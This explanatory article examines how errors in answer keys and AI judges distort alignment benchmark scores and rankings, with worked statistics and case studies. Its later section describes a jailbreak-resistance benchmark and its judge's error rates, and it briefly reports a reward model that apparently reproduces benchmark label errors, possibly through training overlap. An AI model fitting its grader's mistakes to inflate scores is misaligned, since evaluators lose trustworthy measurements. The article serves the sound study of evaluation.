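# Treating noisy ground truth as exact in AI alignment evaluations

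## What it means to treat an answer key as exact

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Alignment evaluations test how well a system does this, for instance whether a chatbot tells the truth or helps a stranger plan a crime. Almost all of them compare the system's output with an answer key that records what counts as correct, harmful or better. People or other AI models write the key and get some of it wrong, but evaluators mostly score against it as though it were perfect. This did little harm while AI systems made far more mistakes than the key contained. On some benchmarks, however, the best systems now differ from the key on only a few percent of items, and a good part of those differences come from errors in the key.

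### From answers to a score

An evaluation consists of many items, each a single question or task. The evaluator compares the system's response to each item with either a reference answer, which is a stored solution, or a label, which is a judgement that somebody recorded. A scoring rule turns each comparison into a number, usually 1 or 0, and the average over all items is the score that appears on a leaderboard.

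*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, uses much the same vocabulary. It adds the term "measurement construct" for what an evaluator wants to know about, and defines it as abstract and not directly measurable, which means that a score is always an indirect measure of it.

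Three settings recur in alignment work. The example items here are invented.

In a benchmark with an answer key, the evaluator stores in advance the answers that will count as right. For example, a truthfulness test might ask which planet has the most known moons, and whoever wrote the question copied the answer "Jupiter" from an old textbook. Astronomers have since found many more moons around Saturn, so a system that answers "Saturn" is right but scores 0.

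In a safety test, people (raters) or an AI model or classifier (a judge) grade each response after it is written. For example, a user has locked the keys in the car, and the chatbot explains how a locksmith works a wedge and a rod past the door seal. Two raters call the response harmless, but a third calls it harmful because a thief could use it. The evaluator records the majority label, "harmless", and reports the share of all responses labeled "harmful".

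A reward-model benchmark tests a model that has been trained on human or AI preferences to rate responses. Developers use these ratings to train or select other models. Each benchmark item has a preferred and a rejected response, and the reward model earns a point if it rates the preferred one higher. Suppose a user asks whether to lend a brother money. One response recommends a written agreement, and the other recommends giving whatever the user can spare without expecting it back. A Californian rater preferred the written agreement.

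### Truth, label and output

Each of these examples contains a truth X, a label Y and an output F. The truth is the property the evaluator wants to measure. The label is what somebody wrote down about it, such as a reference answer. The output is what the system produced. In the moons item, X is Saturn, Y is Jupiter and F is Saturn.

If s is the scoring rule, the evaluator wants the average of s(F, X) but can only compute the average of s(F, Y). Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, distinguish in the same way between an "ideal" score for weather forecasts and the score that forecasters use in practice. Treating an answer key as exact means computing the average of s(F, Y) and reporting it as the average of s(F, X). The reported average can be too low or too high, because a system loses points when it is right and the key is wrong, and gains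 unearned points when its answer matches an error in the key.

In safety tests, the truth and the label both describe the system's response. The evaluator wants to know what share of responses are harmful but measures the share that raters called harmful. Raters label a response only after the system has produced it, so the label can depend on which system answered. For example, a rater may judge a polite response less harshly than a blunt one with the same content. Label error is called differential error when its rate varies between systems.

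Two rates measure the quality of yes/no labels: sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that raters label positive, and specificity, the share of truly negative cases that they label negative. Their sum minus 1, written J, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for useless ones.

### Why label and truth differ

Some labels are wrong in a way that any careful person with enough time would recognize. The label on the moons item is one example, and real benchmarks contain many more. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models over 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test reward models and judges. They looked for items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to contradict the key. Leaving aside items with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong labels. Land and Bikel relied on an AI model, GPT-5.4,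 to decide which labels were wrong, so the 95% figure rests on judgments that may also contain errors. In one mislabeled item, about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better asserts that Japanese companies expect women to take the lead in meetings. Some errors came from earlier datasets, whose items and labels the benchmark's makers had copied. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that in tests where a model must put data into a fixed format, many apparent model errors were also mistakes in the reference answers.

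All three raters understood the car-lock response, but they draw the line between helpful and harmful in different places, so more checking won't show the dissenting verdict to be a mistake. Experts disagree like this too. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three professional lexicographers reviewed the hardest items of a test in which a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in context. Their agreement was 0.537 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same review changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items, so the benchmark contained both errors and real disagreement, and it took experts to tell them apart. For safety tests, where human labels are noisy for the same reason, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) suggests that future methods may have to treat the truth as a hidden quantity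 and infer it.

In the lending example, the label may accurately record the rater's preference, but one Californian's preference is standing in for that of everyone who will use the model, including people who would find a contract between brothers insulting. This is representativeness error, which occurs when the reference measures a different population, quantity or scale from the intended one, and checking the labels for recording mistakes will not find it.

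Ordinary sampling error comes from the choice of items. A benchmark of 500 questions is a sample of the many its makers could have asked, and a different 500 would have given a slightly different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, therefore separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. Sampling error is the most predictable of these errors, since using four times as many items cuts it in half.

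Adding test items does not remove the bias caused by errors in the answer key. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, that the errors fall on easy and hard items alike, and that a system is truly right on 90% of items and never gives the same wrong answer as the key (own calculation). Its expected score is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. At that score, the usual 95% confidence interval on 200 items runs from about 80.6% to 90.4%, which just includes the true figure of 90%. On 20,000 items it runs from 85.0% to 86.0%, which excludes it.

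The choice of graders causes a similar problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges grade 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, compared with 20.8% for differences between items within a hazard category. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items grew, because they leave out the variation from picking one judge and one prompt. Averaging over more judges helps, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share. Messing states that the method measures reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements would agree, and that finding out which judge is correct requires outside evidence.

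The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sound advice, but if evaluators then take the human judgements as exact, they still fail to account for errors in the human judgements themselves.

### The same problem in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have dealt with imperfect answer keys for longer than AI researchers have. In forecast verification, they compare each forecast with an observation, or a good estimate, of what happened. The observations come from instruments, which are imperfect. A rain gauge under a tree catches too little rain, and a gauge on a hilltop is a poor guide to rainfall in the valley. The difference between a measurement and the truth is called observation error, and a wrong label in an AI evaluation is the same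 kind of error.

| Weather | Answer-key benchmark | Safety test | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual weather (X) | The right answer | Whether the response is in fact harmful | Which response is in fact better |
| Forecast (F) | The system's answer | The system's response | The reward model's ranking |
| Instrument | Author of the key | Rater or judge | Rater or judge |
| Observation (Y) | Reference answer | "Harmful" or "harmless" | "Preferred" and "rejected" |
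| Forecast score | Share of answers that match the key | Share of responses with the label "harmful" | Share of pairs ranked as in the labels |

The safety column fits least well. A response doesn't predict its own label, and the rater reads the response before labelling it, whereas a rain gauge's reading doesn't depend on the forecast. The match is much closer when the system under test is a safety classifier, because its output is a prediction about whether something is harmful.

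The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group, lists sources of observation error in its guide to verification methods, then concedes, "Rightly or wrongly, most of the time we ignore the errors". The group defends this as safe as long as forecast errors are much larger than observation errors. Philippov and colleagues similarly argue that trusting the labels in their own field was reasonable while systems were far less accurate than the labels. Frontier models now cluster near 95% on the corrected benchmark, and annotation errors can reverse the ranking of two models a fraction of a point apart.

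Recent weather research suggests that skewed observations can be a poor guide to which forecast is better when the competitors are close, though the working group holds that they can still give a good idea. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares three AI weather models with HRES, a physics-based model, on the record-breaking temperatures of 2020. Against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and an earlier physics-based model, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES. Against HRES-fc0, a reference from HRES's own system, HRES did best. For record winds, HRES did best against both references. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out that ERA5 is also the main training data for many AI weather models, though changing the reference left its own results broadly the same. *HealDA* (2026) found that switching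 the reference alone can shift apparent skill by nearly a day, because errors are smaller against a smoother reference whichever model made the forecast.

Noisy observations can also make a perfect forecast look faulty. In an example from Bessac and Naveau, the forecast and the true weather both have a variance of 2, but the observations have a variance of 3, so the forecast looks too narrow, as if the forecaster were overconfident. To correct for this, meteorologists have developed error-corrected scores, which they compute from the observations Y but which match, on average, the score that the true values X would have given. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies these scores to AI weather models.

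### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Forecasters often state probabilities, and so do many AI judges and safety classifiers. The standard way to score a probability for a yes/no event goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing what to forecast with an eye on the score instead of the sky. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

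B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. This form, used in the verification guide at CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original also included the errors for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. On that scale, Brier's ten example forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. If a system only answers yes or no, every pᵢ is 1 or 0, so B is the share of wrong answers and ordinary accuracy is 1 − B.

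What makes the Brier score resistant to gaming is that it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the reward that a forecaster who believes Q can expect from stating P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no other statement beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards. The Brier score is a penalty, so the inequality turns round.)

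Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who states p can expect a Brier score of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)² and is smallest at p = 0.7. Now suppose the gauge misses one rainy day in ten and never records rain on a dry day. It will record rain with probability 0.63, and the expected score becomes 0.2331 + (p − 0.63)².

| Stated probability of rain | Expected Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the gauge |
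|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.63 | 0.215 | **0.233** |
| 0.70 | **0.210** | 0.238 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.370 |

*Own calculation; the best score in each column is in bold.*

When forecasts are scored against the gauge, the honest forecast of 70% does worse than one of 63%. The Brier score is still proper for predicting Y, so it favors a forecaster who has learned how the gauge fails. An AI system could gain the same advantage if its training data contained the same errors as the labels later used to grade it. Land and Bikel may have found an example in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high-scoring reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, against 38% for its peers. They suspect either that its 40 million training pairs overlapped with the benchmarks' sources or that its training had fitted the benchmark too closely, but the response data alone aren't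 enough to tell which.

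## How wrong labels change scores, gaps and rankings

The easiest label errors to analyze are random ones, which no system can learn to imitate. Suppose that every question in a benchmark has a yes-or-no answer, and that the key has the wrong answer on a share e of the questions, the flip rate. The flips fall on easy and hard questions alike. A system that is truly right on a share a of the questions can earn a point in two ways. It can be right where the key is right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the questions, or wrong where the key is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − a)e, because with only two possible answers any two wrong ones match. Its measured accuracy m is the sum:

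m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

At a flip rate of 5%, a system with a true accuracy of 99% scores 94.1%, and one with 95% scores 90.5%. The gap between them shrinks only slightly, from 4 points to 3.6, because the equation multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e, here 0.9. The error rates change much more, rising from 1% to 5.9% for the better system and from 5% to 9.5% for the weaker one. A developer who had cut mistakes by 80% would see a cut of only 38% (own calculation).

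Random flips preserve the order of two systems on average, as long as e is below 50%, but they make the order harder to detect. How much harder depends on whether both systems answer the same questions. If each system gets its own set, the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 138 questions per system with a perfect key and about 419 with the noisy key. If both systems answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently, the number rises only from 138 to 171 (own calculation). A wrong label can't affect the gap on a question where both systems give the same answer, because they get the same score either way.

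### More than two possible answers

In a multiple-choice test with k options, a wrong answer doesn't have to match a wrong key. If the author's mistakes and the system's mistakes both fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options, they coincide with probability 1/(k − 1), and the equation becomes

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

| Possible answers | Measured, true accuracy 99% | Measured, true accuracy 95% | Gap |
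|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.10% | 90.50% | 3.60 points |
| 4 | 94.07% | 90.33% | 3.73 points |
| Open-ended | 94.05% | 90.25% | 3.80 points |

*Own calculation, with a flip rate of 5%.*

With more than two options, a system's wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label by chance, so gaps between systems shrink a little less than with two. The best system still loses about five points. But wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the options. A question often has one tempting wrong answer, and if the question's author chose it, many systems will too. In the extreme case, every mistaken system picks the author's wrong answer, and the two-option figures apply again.

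### Unequal error rates and rare events

Raters in a safety test may miss harmful responses more often than they condemn harmless ones, or the reverse, so a single flip rate isn't enough. Let t be the true share of harmful responses, q1 the raters' sensitivity and q0 their specificity. Raters label a response "harmful" either because it is harmful and they catch it, or because it is harmless and they get it wrong. The share with that label is

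p = t·q1 + (1 − t)(1 − q0) = (1 − q0) + J·t

where J = q1 + q0 − 1. Statisticians know J as Youden's index, and here it is the slope of a straight line: when the true rate rises by one point, the measured rate rises by J points. At J = 0 the line is flat, and below 0 it slopes the wrong way and the worse system looks better. The flip-rate equation is the special case where both error rates equal e, which makes J equal to 1 − 2e.

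With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.85. That sounds respectable, and for common events it is.

| True rate of harm | Measured rate | Share of "harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 96% |

*Own calculation, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.*

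Near the top of the table, the labels are almost useless for estimating the level of harm. A model that never produces anything harmful still has a measured rate of 5%, and a model with a true rate of 1% measures only 13% lower than one with a true rate of 2%. This happens because harmless responses far outnumber harmful ones. Of 10,000 responses from the 2% model, 200 are harmful and raters catch 180 of them, but they also mislabel 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. When the true rate is above one third, missed cases outnumber false alarms and the measured rate is too low.

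For rare harms, the measured level depends almost entirely on specificity. At a true rate of 2%, one point of specificity moves the measured rate by 0.98 points, while one point of sensitivity moves it by 0.02. Both count equally toward J, and so toward gaps. Telling the 2% model from the 1% model also takes far more data. The difference reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 1,130 responses per model with perfect labels, and at about 6,250 with these labels (own calculation). Giving both models the same prompts helps less than it does in a benchmark with a shared key, because each response gets its own label, with its own chance of error. An evaluator who knows q1 and q0 can solve the equation for t, which removes the bias but not the need for more data.

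### When systems share the key's mistakes

All of this assumes that label errors have nothing to do with what the systems answer. For a benchmark with a fixed key, there is an equation that drops the assumption. Consider only the questions on which the key is wrong. Let u be the share of them that a system answers correctly, and h the share on which it gives the key's own wrong answer. Everywhere else the scoring is right, so the whole difference between measured and true accuracy comes from these questions:

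m − a = e(h − u)

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a system that answers all the mislabeled items correctly loses e from its score, and one that reproduces every error gains e. Wrong labels can therefore affect two systems differently, which random flips don't allow for. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a two-response benchmark had wrong labels like those that Land and Bikel detected. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with 78% of those labels, would gain 2.8 points, while its peers, which agreed with 38%, would lose 1.2. That would shift the gap by four points in Skywork's favor (own calculation).

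The equation also implies that if 5% of the key is wrong, a system that never repeats the key's mistakes can't score above 95%. A system that scores 97% must be reproducing at least 40% of those mistakes (own calculation), whether because it learned from the same faulty source, had access to the key, or tends to make the same mistakes.

Measuring h and u in practice means correcting a benchmark and scoring the same systems again. In an influential early study from 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used machine-learning test sets, asked people to check them, and showed that the errors can change which model ranks higher. Researchers have since audited much harder tests.

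### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis. It found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

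In response, a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the exam as a whole and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. If a single dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% becomes 25%. So a good part of the difference between 18% and 29% may come from the rule for calling an answer wrong. On questions this hard, the flip rate e depends on which experts are asked and how many of them have to object.

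The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version meant to change over time, and later released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists HLE-Diamond as a current test and the original exam as a legacy one.

A team at Alibaba attempted a full repair in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question and answer, and the team ran several AI models eight times on each question to see whether they could reproduce the answer. In-house experts then decided which questions passed. Only 668 passed unchanged. Two independent expert teams proposed repairs for those that looked fixable, which produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the question needed knowledge the team didn't have.

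Those counts overstate the problem for scoring, because some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which graders ignore. Dividing each model's gain on the full set by its gain on the questions whose problem or answer changed gives a better estimate. The ratio is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a change that could affect scores (own calculation).

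Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because different hardware routines round numbers slightly differently. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, though an engineer who has seen the logs might agree with the original answer.

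| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Original, changed questions only | Revised, changed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
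| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

*Accuracy in the tests of Zhai and colleagues, averaged over five runs per question.*

Correcting the answer key raised every model's score by 7.8 to 11.5 points and didn't change the order on the full exam, apart from breaking a tie. Several gaps between models narrowed. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 to 2.4. If the key's errors had been random, correcting them would have widened the gaps.

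The last column suggests why. After correction, the changed questions were easier for every model than the exam as a whole. Humanity's Last Exam had kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong. An easy question passes that filter mainly when its key is wrong, and once somebody fixes the key, most models can answer the question. Another possibility is that the revisers, who had AI-generated answers as auxiliary evidence, leaned toward the answers that models tend to give. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

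The wrong answers in the key also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because confident correct answers were marked wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after correction.

### Filters that collect wrong labels

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the filtering effect directly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by the object in each. Two groups have relabeled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so the errors in the original labels are unusually well known. About 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the relabeling that Guo treats as the main reference. Guo kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers in the study got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. About one in five of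 the mislabeled images passed this filter, compared with fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labeled ones (own calculation).

Across hundreds of such filters, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halved. This increase isn't inevitable. ImageNet-A, a published benchmark that also kept only images classifiers got wrong, had about 10% wrong labels by one annotator's count, no more than ImageNet itself. Its makers let the classifiers choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which removes many images without singling out the mislabeled ones. People then picked out clear single-object images.

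ImageNet-Hard's labels were worse. Its makers kept images that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, couldn't classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored 103 models on that half, and the results depended heavily on the correction rule. Adding the relabelers' classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this lenient rule still gives a point for matching a wrong original label. A strict rule accepts only classes that people found in the image and excludes images where they found none. Under that rule, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

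In the strict result, h and u nearly cancel. Of the best model's original errors, 26% were rescored as correct, which added about nine points, while 13% of its original successes were rescored as wrong, which removed about eight (own calculation from Guo's percentages). In those lost successes, the model had named objects that weren't there. Of the 103 models, 81 had been trained on ImageNet's own labels in some form, which may be how models learn to do this.

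Rankings moved little under either approach. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.93 between the original and strict rankings. That means about one in 29 pairs of models changed order (own calculation). Models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

τ can be high even when correcting the labels shifts the results of a whole family of models. Guo also looked at effective robustness, meaning how much better a model does on hard images than its accuracy on ordinary ones would suggest. For 22 models that match images to text without using ImageNet's labels, effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard rose from −3.7 points to +2.1 after correction, which reversed the conclusion about the family. The evidence for the change of sign is weaker than the evidence for the shift, because AI judges supplied the corrections outside the ImageNet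 half. On the half that people had relabeled, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

### A correction that changed the leader

The word-sense benchmark of Philippov and colleagues gives the cleanest measurement, because they changed only the answer key. They scored each system's answers to the same 4,861 items three times, using the original labels, a 2022 correction by another group, and their own further correction.

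| System | Original key | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% |

*Selected results from Philippov and colleagues; the last four are specialized systems trained for this task.*

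The two corrections together raised the three frontier models' scores by 9.6 to 10.2 points, and those of ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM by 3.1 to 3.7. The relative difference was larger for the second correction alone, which added 2.8 to 3.8 points for the frontier models and 0.4 to 0.7 for the other three systems. SANDWiCH's score fell with each correction. It ranked first of eleven systems on the original answer key and sixth on both corrected keys, behind the three frontier models and two smaller language models.

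Random errors can't produce this pattern. If they had lowered GPT-5.5's score from 95.6% to 85.4%, they would also have lowered ConSeC's from 84.9% to about 76% (own calculation, ignoring chance matches), but ConSeC scored 81.8% on the original key. The older systems must have received credit for wrong answers on mislabeled items, or lost little on those items because their answers were also wrong under the corrected key. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the older systems still share many of the key's remaining errors. On the 211 items whose labels changed in the last step, Claude Fable 5's accuracy rose by 76 points.

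The reviewers saw only items on which at least six of eight variants of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing label, so no other labels could change. This must favor GPT-5.5 to some degree, and probably favors language models in general. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection and had no part in it, still gained 3.3 points on the last step. So the direction of the score changes looks solid, but their size is less certain, since a different panel might have found different errors, including some that language models make.

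The table also shows that the order of the three frontier models means little, since each version of the key puts a different one first. With the best labels available, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.95, so the difference is not statistically significant.

Some of the largest changes in ranking come from how answers are matched to the key. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes an audit of nine benchmarks. Researchers used statistics and an AI model to flag questions for human review, and found that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. In one benchmark, the key had "$5" and the scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After a benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 went from third lowest to second place. Formatting errors can easily change rankings because a model that always writes "$5.00" loses the point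 every time, while models that use the key's format lose nothing. When many models have nearly the same score, a few such questions are enough to move one from the bottom to the top.

### When a result survives

Since h − u lies between −1 and 1, true accuracy on a benchmark's questions is always within e of the measured figure. A claim about a model's accuracy is safe only if e is small compared with the differences in accuracy that matter for that claim. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 60% means the true figure is between 55% and 65%, which may be precise enough. But a measured 95% could then come from a system that makes no mistakes or from one that gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

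The worst-case error in the gap between two systems is twice as large, because wrong labels can raise one system's score and lower the other's. A measured lead of more than 2e therefore can't be an artifact of the key. At a 5% error rate, that means a lead of more than ten points, which few leaders on a mature benchmark have. The actual error is usually much smaller than the worst case. With a quarter of its key in doubt, Humanity's Last Exam could in principle have had gaps off by 50 points. Its ranking stayed the same because the errors lowered all seven models' scores by similar amounts, but nobody could have known that before the key was corrected. The word-sense benchmark had fewer errors, yet its leader fell to sixth place after correction. Similar systems with similar training tend to lose similar amounts, so a ranking of frontier models is more reliable than a comparison between a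 frontier model and a specialized system trained on labels from the same source as the key, unless the frontier models' scores are so close that a few labels decide the order.

When two systems have close scores, an expert can settle their order by checking only the questions on which they give different answers, since only those can affect the gap. If the systems agree on 960 of 1,000 questions, checking and correcting the labels on the other 40 removes every label error that could have changed their order on that test, even if dozens of wrong labels remain elsewhere (own calculation). Those remaining errors would still make both systems' scores inaccurate.

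This shortcut isn't available for safety tests, because each response has its own label. A ranking of models by how often they cause rare harms holds only if raters are equally strict with each model. Suppose one model has a true harm rate of 2% and raters judge it with 95% specificity, giving a measured rate of 6.7%. If they judge a second model, with a true rate of 1%, with only 94% specificity, its measured rate is 6.84% and it looks more dangerous than the first. A difference of 0.86 points in specificity is enough to make the measured rates equal (own calculation).

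## Errors made by the graders of safety tests

A single safety test can produce tens of thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so most evaluators use an AI judge and ask people only to check the judge. The evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts to each system, the judge marks each response as violating or non-violating, and the evaluator reports the share marked violating as the unsafe-response rate. To check the judge, people label a smaller set of responses and the evaluator runs the judge on the same set. Comparing the two sets of labels gives two error rates: the share of violating responses that the judge passes (1 − q1) and the share of non-violating responses that it flags (1 − q0).

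Those two rates describe the judge only on the responses that people labeled. Using them to interpret the test assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on the test's own responses. This assumption is false in at least one prominent benchmark.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a system's safeguards. In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a test of how well systems resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers gave eight open-weight systems 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, first as written (the baseline) and then in altered forms. The Resilience Gap is the rise in the unsafe-response rate from the baseline to the altered prompts. The results cover eleven kinds of alteration. The researchers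 dropped a twelfth because of a limitation in the judge.

The judge is an ensemble of AI models. It first checks for a clear refusal, which counts as non-violating. It gives any other response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behavior as acceptable ("legitimization") and one for giving practical help ("enablement"). For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response violating. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

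To check the judge, the team collected 859 responses from 12 systems to altered versions of 15 prompts. Nine reviewers independently labeled 40 of the responses, and a single reviewer labeled each of the other 819. On the 40, inter-rater reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. The verdict can be more reliable than its parts because the rule for reaching it discards a lot of disagreement. If two reviewers score a response 0 and 1, both still reach "non-violating". If each gives a single 2, but on different scales, both reach "violating". The 0.88 figure applies to only the 40 shared responses, less than 5% of the set, and inter-rater reliability can't be calculated for responses that only one person labeled.

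Measured against these labels, the judge passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of non-violating ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to increase false alarms, and they say both rates are above their target.

### A score that the judge could not have given

With those error rates, the equation for unequal errors from the previous section becomes

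p = 0.379 + 0.457t

where t is the true share of violating responses and p is the share that the judge flags. A system that never gave a violating response would still score 37.9% unsafe, and no system could score lower. Yet the average reported rates are 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% with altered prompts. Solving the equation for t gives true rates of −59% and −42% (own calculation).

The baseline has 264 × 8 = 2,112 responses, and the published percentages imply that the judge flagged 234 of them. At the measured false-alarm rate, it should have flagged at least 800. For violent crimes, it flagged 3 of 192 responses, when false alarms alone should have produced about 73 flags (own calculation).

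The judge flagged 37.9% of one group of checking responses and 83.6% of the other, so it flagged at least 37.9% of the whole set, but it flagged less than half that share of the test responses. Mistakes by the human reviewers can't explain this gap, because the share flagged doesn't depend on which labels are correct. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If half of the 859 responses were non-violating, the 95% margin on the false-alarm rate would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more because so many responses share a prompt (own calculation). Unless the judge's settings changed between the check and the test, which Maple and colleagues don't report, the two sets of responses must differ in a way that affects how often the judge flags them.

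The reported rates limit how high the judge's false-alarm rate on the test could have been. As long as the judge flags violating responses more often than non-violating ones, that rate can't exceed the share of all responses it flags, so it was at most 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% with altered prompts (own calculation). The judge therefore did better on the test than its published error rate suggests, though by an unknown amount.

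The previous release has the same problem in a milder form. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 text systems with a judge that missed 17.1% of violating responses and flagged 29.7% of non-violating ones in a 921-item checking set. The average baseline rate was 20.1% unsafe, again below the minimum, since a judge with these error rates would flag 29.7% of responses even if none were violating. With altered prompts the average was 39.9%, which is possible but, taken at face value, would imply a true rate of about 19%, or half the reported one (own calculation). In its FAQ for that version, MLCommons described the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

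### Why the error rates didn't transfer

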